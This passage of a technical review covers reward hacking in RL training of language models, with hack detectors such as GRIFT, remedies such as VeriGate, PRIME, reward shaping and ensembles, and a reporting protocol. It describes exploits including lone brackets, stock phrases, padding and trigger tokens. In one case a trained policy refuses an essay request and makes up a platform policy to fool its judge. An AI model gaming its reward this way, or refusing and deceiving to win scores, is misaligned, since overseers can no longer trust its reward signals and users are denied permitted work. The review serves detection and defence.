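4. Inspect the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacks. In the experiments, a strong language model did this.

A response's score depends on its distance from the two centres.

GRIFT was tested on mathematics and code tasks with leaked answers, in the same set-up as the TRACE experiments, and on multiple-choice logic questions that a policy could answer by guessing. The figures are F1 scores from checkpoints before hacking became dominant, and most are approximate.

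| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Language model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first 10 steps | 76–77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |
| Code | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Logic questions | 80% | 60% | 40% |

TRACE did much worse in mathematics here than in its own paper, probably because of timing. The paper's test began once the hacking policy was already earning more reward than an honest one. The checkpoints here come from the period when hacking was still spreading, and detecting it that early is more useful but evidently harder.

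The comparison somewhat favours GRIFT because only GRIFT uses inspected examples. Clustering the model's internal activations instead of its gradients gave an F1 of 65–66% over the first ten steps in mathematics, so the gradients seem to add information.

F1 also depends on how common hacks are. By step 30, hacks made up 78.3% of responses to the logic questions. If hacks are the positive class, a detector that flagged every response at that point would have an F1 of 88%. The table is therefore better evidence of which method performs best than of how reliable any of them is.

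In mathematics, GRIFT's F1 fell to 16% at step 20, when 92% of responses were hacks. Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute this to the clustering, which favours groups of similar size. The same preference could be a problem while an exploit still appears in only 1% of outputs. GRIFT is also slow. At the reported average of 2.82 minutes per response, 1,000 responses would take 47 hours without parallel computing.

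These experiments did not involve neural scorers either. Tiwari and colleagues did use neural scorers in a test that rewords a policy's outputs and scores them again, but this test detects only exploits that depend on wording.

### When the oracle is fooled too

An audit fails if the policy's exploits also work on the oracle. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, saw this happen with everyday instructions and creative writing. Their oracle, or "gold-standard judge", was GPT-OSS-120B, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score directly, while others first reasoned in writing, which they had learned by imitating the oracle's reasoning.

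Policies trained against the direct judges hacked in the usual way, with their training reward rising and the oracle's score eventually falling. Larger judges delayed the hacking, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose. The oracle's score climbed slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster, which would look like a breakthrough on a plot of the two rewards.

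The outputs showed that the model was exploiting the oracle. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the trained Llama-3.1-8B refused and cited a platform policy against writing essays. It then wrote a marker for the end of the response, praised its own refusal, and made up a policy that prohibited exactly this request. All 100 inspected outputs followed this strategy. The researchers rewrote the oracle's instructions to target the strategy, but the oracle still gave high scores.

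The strategy also fooled a judge that had no part in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the policy's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and gave the policy a score of 89.6%. Using a different company's model as the oracle is therefore not enough. A panel of judges may not be enough either, since Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that they amounted to about two independent votes.

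The result does not apply directly to mathematics with short answers, because a rule-based check would reject a refusal, which contains no number to match. The risk remains when the oracle is a language model. GPT-4o detected the lone brackets in Huang and colleagues' run, but Zhao and colleagues found that it often accepted "Let's do this step by step." as an answer. A policy that learned to write that sentence could raise both curves together. Proofs are closer to the creative-writing case because they usually have no answer for a rule to check. No experiment described here has shown a mathematical policy fooling its oracle this thoroughly, but agreement between two language models is weak evidence that it has not happened.

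Reading even a small sample of outputs is a useful safeguard. If 5% of high-scoring outputs share an obvious exploit, a random sample of 60 of them will include at least one example about 95% of the time. Subtle mathematical errors are harder to catch because the reader has to be able to recognise them.

Wang, Hao and colleagues tried to automate the reading with an agent that examines logged prompts, outputs and scores, without access to the judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, it flagged all six hacked runs. With six runs, that result is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 61%, and it does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

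### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor guide

Choosing a robust scorer before training would be easier than detecting hacking during it, but accuracy on a fixed test set does not identify one. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, a 14-billion-parameter direct judge agreed with the oracle slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But the oracle's scores fell only for policies trained against the direct judge. Giving that judge rubrics written by the oracle raised its agreement to 89.7, but policies still hacked it.

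An exploit as damaging as the lone bracket may barely affect a verifier's test accuracy. Suppose two verifiers give the same verdicts on 1,995 ordinary answers, but only one accepts lone brackets. If five lone brackets are added to make a test set of 2,000, the verifiers' accuracies differ by 0.25 percentage points. Without the brackets, their accuracies are identical.

A more accurate scorer may also bring little benefit even when the policy isn't exploiting it. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify classified answers far more accurately than a rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In another study in their review, a checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark, yet it trained better policies. Very inaccurate judges tend to harm training, so a benchmark can rule out bad scorers even if it can't identify the most robust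 one.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their verifiers well enough for others to reproduce the errors, and they propose a reporting protocol.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version, settings for extracting answers, what it can handle, whether it judges whole outputs or parts, and any output limit; the evaluation grader separately |
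| Verifier errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or J with its uncertainty, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; results of adversarial tests; share of invalid verdicts |
| Training | Oracle reward beside training reward; final and best checkpoints; pass@1 and pass@k; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; benchmarks newer than the model and a test for contamination; results by problem and category |
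| Rewards without reference labels | How often the reward itself is right, as well as how often the policy's self-generated labels are |
| Data and release | Checked reference answers; training examples from other models filtered by true reward; published verdicts and code |

Reporting both the best and final checkpoints shows whether a run collapsed after its peak. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, training on a model's own wrong answers lowered pass@k below the untrained model's for every k above 1. The protocol also warns against treating entropy, the randomness of the policy's word choices, as a sign of healthy training.

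Results by category can reveal errors that are not visible in an average. One verifier that was not given reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems, but 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter.

Measuring error rates only at the start and end of training would show that a verifier had become less reliable, but not when. The protocol's oracle curve would show when this happened only if developers sampled it often enough. The curve would not have exposed the invented platform policies, because the oracle's score was rising too. Gupta and Joshi list hacking of the oracle as an open problem.

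## What prevents the exploitation, and at what cost?

A policy cannot exploit a learned reward model that plays no part in its training. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on mathematics, code and logic using only rule-based rewards. The rules compared final answers with references, ran programs against tests and checked that the reasoning appeared between the required tags. DeepSeek left out neural reward models because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of compute and complicated the process.

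The accuracy of R1-Zero, a version that learned from these rules alone, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 over 10,400 updates. The developers also tried PRMs but dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists their objections: a step is hard to define in general reasoning, its correctness is hard to judge, and a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". The last claim is too strong, because Cheng and colleagues kept one PRM run stable by adding a correctness reward for a tenth of the problems. A run that gave the PRM more weight did collapse.

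### What rules give up

Rule-based rewards limit reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek used human annotations for supervised training and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. R1's last training stage had 1,700 steps and used learned preference rewards only in the final 400, because DeepSeek found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

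That stage raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of everyday requests, from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. However, a language model grades ArenaHard, and DeepSeek used the ArenaHard prompt format to collect the preferences that trained its helpfulness reward model. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a closer fit to that style of judging.

Rules also provide no signal on problems where every sampled answer is wrong. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often this happens. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 45.6% of MATH problems earned no reward before training, and 39.9% still earned none after one pass through the data. On DAPO-MATH, a harder set, the share fell from 82.9% to 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model did only slightly better.

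### Using the PRM only when every answer fails

VeriGate fills this gap by using a PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong, computing the advantages from the PRM's step scores. Groups with both correct and incorrect answers get the ordinary GRPO update, and the PRM is also not used when every answer is correct.

When the PRM is in use, each step receives the sum of its own score and all later scores in the solution. If r_k is the score of step k and S is the number of steps, step j receives

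c_j = r_j + r_{j+1} + … + r_S.

The algorithm then subtracts the mean of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained with the Qwen PRM. AMC is a small set of competition problems.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| PRM only (product of step scores) | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
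| Product of step scores, only when every answer fails | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every problem | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

The gate alone prevented the collapse. It raised GSM8K accuracy from 31.2% to 71.0% without any change to how the reward combined the step scores.

VeriGate's benefit over training on correct answers alone is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% and 12% for the two model sizes, but these are averages of relative gains. At the larger size, solving one more of AIME's 30 problems raised accuracy from 6.67% to 10.00%, which counts as a 50% gain. Average accuracy over the six benchmarks rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. At the smaller size, Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that uses no PRM, scored 44.4% on MATH500, higher than VeriGate.

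The collapse also did not occur in every setting. The 7-billion-parameter policy reached 92.0% on GSM8K when trained on the PRM alone, compared with 92.3% with correctness rewards. Its size may not be the reason it didn't collapse, because Agrawal and colleagues updated only a small set of added parameters in that policy.

They also prove that one kind of scoring error has no effect on VeriGate. If some habit raises every c_j in the group by the same amount, or multiplies them all by the same positive factor, the normalisation cancels the change. This result does not cover padding, which raises the sums of the steps before it. For example, if two failed solutions share the same two opening steps, each scoring 0.9, and the second adds four empty steps scoring 0.13 each, the first step's advantage is +1.11 in the short solution and +1.81 in the padded one. The empty steps get negative advantages,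 so the incentive is mixed, but the proof does not rule out padding. In any case, a limit of 512 tokens per response left the smaller policy little room to pad.

The gate's main weakness is that it gives the PRM control on the hardest problems. Agrawal and colleagues' own plots show that the PRM's scores match correctness fairly well on MATH500 but much worse on OlympiadBench and DAPO-MATH. On DAPO-MATH, the PRM would determine the update for about four fifths of the problems. If an exploit spread from there to easier problems, the correctness reward would discourage it wherever another answer in the group was right. It would not discourage a policy from using the exploit only on problems it could not solve.

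Scores from two PRMs suggest that VeriGate stopped some exploitation of the Qwen PRM. Solutions from the policy trained only on the Qwen PRM scored 0.51 on that PRM and 0.03 on the *Math-Shepherd* PRM. VeriGate's solutions scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as better reasoning, but the two policies' answers were correct at about the same low rate (1.7% and 1.6%), so the evidence for better reasoning is a higher score from a second, weaker PRM.

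### Rewards that cancel out over a solution

Potential-based shaping takes a different approach, using the PRM on every problem but preventing its scores from changing which solution earns the most. Let Φ(s) be a number attached to each partial solution s, such as a PRM's estimate that it will succeed. Step t, which extends s_{t−1} to s_t, earns an extra reward

F_t = Φ(s_t) − Φ(s_{t−1}).

Over a solution with K steps, the intermediate terms cancel, and the extra rewards add up to Φ(s_K) − Φ(s_0). If Φ is zero for every finished solution, this total is −Φ(s_0), which is the same for every solution to a given problem because s_0 is the problem before any step. Each solution then earns its correctness reward R minus the same constant, so the ranking of solutions and the optimal policy do not change.

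The result also holds partway through a solution. From step t onwards, the policy receives a total reward of R − Φ(s_{t−1}). It has already written s_{t−1}, so only R can still change, and adding high-scoring steps does not by itself increase the total.

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two later versions of this idea to PRMs. The first, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), subtracts the solution's average step score from each step score. The adjusted scores add up to zero, so the total reward is exactly R. The second, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes the scores only where they would alter which solution is best. In those cases, it lowers the reward of a wrong solution or raises that of a correct one just enough to prevent that.

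Forbes and colleagues tested both on about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions, with every line labelled +1 or −1. For each question, they checked which solutions had the highest total reward.

| Reward | Wrong solutions that came top | Correct solutions that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness plus step scores | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% |

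These percentages are shares of all solutions, 52.2% of which were correct. The 3.2% is a better measure of hacking than the 44.8%, which overstates the danger because it includes correct solutions that lost only to another correct solution with more good lines.

The test also puts Delta at a disadvantage. Delta's total reward is the correctness reward plus the first step's score. In this test a correct answer was worth 1, so a wrong solution with a good first step earned 1 and a correct solution with a bad first step earned 0. Gao, Xu and colleagues gave 5 points for a correct answer and at most 1 for a step, and with those values a wrong solution cannot score higher than a correct one under Delta.

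Forbes and colleagues report no training run. Their guarantee covers only the optimal policy, which real training may never reach. It also preserves whatever is optimal under R, so if R comes from a verifier that accepts a lone bracket, the lone bracket remains optimal.

Standard GRPO uses only a solution's total reward, and GRM makes that total equal to R, so the PRM has no effect and groups in which every answer fails still provide no signal. To benefit from the step scores, the algorithm has to credit each step with the rewards that follow it, but this weakens the guarantee. Suppose a solution has three steps and the first two score 0.5 each. The last step earns its score minus the average of all three, which is +0.27 if it scores 0.9 and −0.27 if it scores 0.1. It therefore still gains from a high PRM score, whether or not the answer is right. The original form of shaping avoids this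 because its past terms do not depend on later steps.

*Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues) also claims to mitigate hacking by changing how the step scores combine, but without a comparable guarantee. Its formula divides a weighted average of the step scores by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps. The division discourages padding, but it also favours writing a whole solution as one step. If every step scores 0.9, the reward is 0.69 for one step, 0.44 for five and 0.19 for a hundred.

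The weights are larger for early steps and for steps with high scores. If the third step of a five-step solution scores 0.1 and the others score 0.9, the third step gets less than 1% of the weight. This is nearly the opposite of scoring a solution by its worst step. Accuracy on MATH500 still rose from 84.6% to 88.0% for the stronger of the two models. But the training mixture gave correctness more weight than the PRM (4 to 3), so the result does not show that the formula prevented hacking.

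### Retraining the scorer

All of these methods keep the scorer fixed while the policy changes. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that, with a fixed PRM fitted to 10,000 attempts at a task, the process reward kept rising during training while the success rate peaked and then fell. The paper considers two possible causes: the policy moved too far from the attempts used to train the PRM, and there were too few of those attempts.

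Collecting new step labels throughout training is expensive. PRIME, a method that Cui and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this by using an implicit PRM, a design from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The scorer is a language model q, paired with a fixed reference model π_ref. The reward for a whole solution y to problem x is

β log [q(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where β is a constant. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into one term for each token. If q finds three steps 2, 0.5 and 3 times as likely as the reference model does, the steps earn 0.69β, −0.69β and 1.10β, and the solution earns β log 3, or 1.10β.

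Developers train q only on whether whole solutions are correct, and the step rewards follow from the formula. As *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes, PRIME can therefore update the scorer during training with the policy's newest solutions and the results of an answer check. This counters exploits directly because, if the policy starts to write a phrase the scorer overrates, wrong solutions containing it soon appear in the scorer's training data and become more numerous as the exploit spreads.

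The alternative is to train the PRM once and not update it. Gupta and Joshi cite PRIME for the finding that such an offline PRM loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds. That supports updating the PRM, but it does not show that updating prevents hacking. *Step-GRPO* is inconsistent about whether PRIME avoids hacking. It first credits PRIME with improving reasoning "without reward hacking", but later lists it among methods that often overfit to static PRMs and show hacking, although PRIME's scorer is not static.

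PRIME needs a correctness label for every new solution, so it suits tasks where rule-based checks already work. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that it applies only where the outcome is either right or wrong. If the answer check has an exploitable error, the scorer will learn that error too. The labels also determine only a solution's total reward. Rewards of 5 and −4 fit a correct two-step solution as well as 0.5 and 0.5 do, so a correct total does not show that the right step got the credit.

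Developers can also repair a scorer after finding an exploit, but the policy may then find another. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a policy trained on a PRM with human-labelled steps learned to output empty or nonsensical responses. The researchers then trained a new scorer on labels from a different PRM instead of human labels. The empty responses disappeared, but the policy began putting its entire solution into one long step.

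*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) finds the same pattern under controlled conditions. When the researchers blocked two of three kinds of exploit, hacking concentrated on the third. Switching to the true reward suppressed hacking but did not remove the policy's ability to hack, and hacking returned quickly once they restored the faulty reward.

Repairing a judge can still be worthwhile. Gupta and Joshi repaired the one that policies had exploited mainly with empty outputs. They searched for tokens that fooled the judge, fine-tuned it to reject them, and trained policies against the new version. The average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the number of collapses across two datasets fell from eight to zero. The median number of false positives fell only from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the drop in the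 average. A new search still found tokens that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

Occasional use of a trusted scorer (an oracle) gives limited protection. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using an oracle on every tenth step let stalled training progress, but only slowly. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

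### Ensembles and KL penalties

Using several scorers should make an exploit harder to find, because it has to work on more than one of them. Coste and colleagues (2023) tested this on instruction-following with the gold-model setup. They trained against either the lowest score in an ensemble or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement, and both methods reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members share some errors.

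The limit follows from the variance of an average. If each of k scorers has error variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average has error variance

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

Adding scorers shrinks the second term but not the first. By this formula, the nine frontier judges that amounted to about two independent votes have a correlation of 0.44. Together they reduce the typical error to 71% of a single judge's, and infinitely many such judges would reduce it only to 66%.

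For exploits, the average correlation matters less than whether one output gets an undeserved high score from every scorer. PRMs trained on the same kind of labels would probably all give "Let's solve this problem step by step" a high score because it contains no error, so even the lowest score would be high.

In VeriGate's comparison of two PRMs on mathematics, an exploit of one did not transfer to the other. The policy trained on the Qwen PRM alone would still beat VeriGate's policy if the two PRMs' scores were averaged (0.27 to 0.17), but it would lose if each policy were judged by the lower of its two average scores (0.03 to 0.14). This supports training on the lowest score, but a policy trained against both PRMs could learn to produce outputs that both overrate.

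Methods that account for correlated errors have given mixed results on fixed outputs. One method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two of the master keys. In another study, aggregation closed at most 11% of the gap between correlated and independent judges. Gupta and Joshi found that neither method had been used in a training run. An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for scoring, which matters most when every member is a large generative model.

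A KL penalty adds little computation, but in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments it worked much like stopping early. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how fast the policy moved but not how far it could end up from its starting point. That freedom allowed a large gain in accuracy with a rule as the reward, but it would also let a policy trained against a learned scorer move towards exploits.

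### Correcting for known error rates

Another remedy is to adjust the update to allow for the verifier's errors rather than remove them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two versions. Both assume that errors are random, with fixed rates of false positives (ρ⁺) and false negatives (ρ⁻).

The *backward* correction replaces the observed reward r̃ with

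r̂ = (r̃ − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

If 20% of wrong answers are accepted (ρ⁺ = 0.2) and 10% of correct answers are rejected (ρ⁻ = 0.1), the corrected reward is 1.14 for an accepted answer and −0.29 for a rejected one. A correct answer then earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. The corrected reward therefore equals the true reward on average, but it becomes very noisy as its denominator, J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, approaches zero.

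The *forward* correction needs only ρ⁻. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ⁻ and rejected ones a weight of ρ⁻ − 1, which are 0.1 and −0.9 in this example. A correct answer's average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and a wrong answer's is 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7. The update therefore pushes the policy away from wrong answers, which on average has the same effect as pushing it towards correct ones.

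Cai and colleagues estimate ρ⁻ by giving a small language-model verifier a random sample of the answers that a rule rejects. Suppose a rule accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the verifier finds 6 correct answers in a sample of 60 rejected ones. That implies about 60 false negatives among the 600, so ρ⁻ is 60/460, or 0.13.

Neither correction would have any effect if it simply replaced the reward in ordinary GRPO. The corrected reward is a shifted and rescaled version of the original, so subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages from both. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their weights after this normalization.

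Under Cai and colleagues' assumptions, random errors shrink the average update by the factor J but do not change its direction. A correction can therefore only restore the update's size or change its random variation. Any larger benefit must come from errors that violate the assumptions or from the change to GRPO's normalisation.

The reported gains from correction vary widely. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier's false negatives depended on format. With real verifiers, the gain over rule-based rewards was 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-Corrected GRPO* reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics with reward models whose error rates were estimated from labelled examples. However, the forward correction failed when wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

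Exploitable errors violate the main assumption, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge when they mention phrases that raise the false-positive rate. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of ordinary wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, but always accepts answers containing "python". After the backward correction, an answer containing "python" still earns more (1.12 every time) than an ordinary correct answer (1 on average).

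### How the remedies compare

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The table includes the scorer-specific fixes from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Error it was tested on | Cost or remaining gap | Tested inside RL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only (*DeepSeek-R1*) | Avoids neural scorers' errors | Needs checkable answers; no signal when every answer fails | Yes |
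| PRM only when every answer fails (VeriGate) | PRM overrating wrong solutions | PRM controls the hardest problems | Yes |
| Clip, Delta or minimum step score | Padding and planning without solving | Policy can still stop early or write one step | Yes |
| Correctness reward on a tenth of problems | Greetings and empty replies | Some reference answers; can still collapse | Yes |
| GRM and ADOPS | Wrong solutions outscoring correct ones | Needs a sound correctness reward | No |
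| Updating the PRM during training (PRIME) | Fixed PRM losing accuracy | A correctness label for every new solution | Yes |
| Fine-tuning a judge on tokens found by search | Tokens that fool the judge | A new search finds more | Yes |
| Judge trained to reject openings (Master-RM) | Openings and punctuation | New exploits untested | No |
| Discriminative verifier | Fake answers | Needs labelled answers and references | Yes |
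| Ensemble of scorers | Errors of preference models | More scoring; shared errors remain | Yes, for instruction-following |
| KL penalty | Overoptimisation in general | Limits useful change as well | Yes |
| Gradient correction | Random and format-dependent errors | Needs error rates; assumes the policy cannot trigger errors | Yes, but not against exploits |
| Oracle on some training steps | Planted triggers | Oracle on up to half the steps; trigger persists | Yes |
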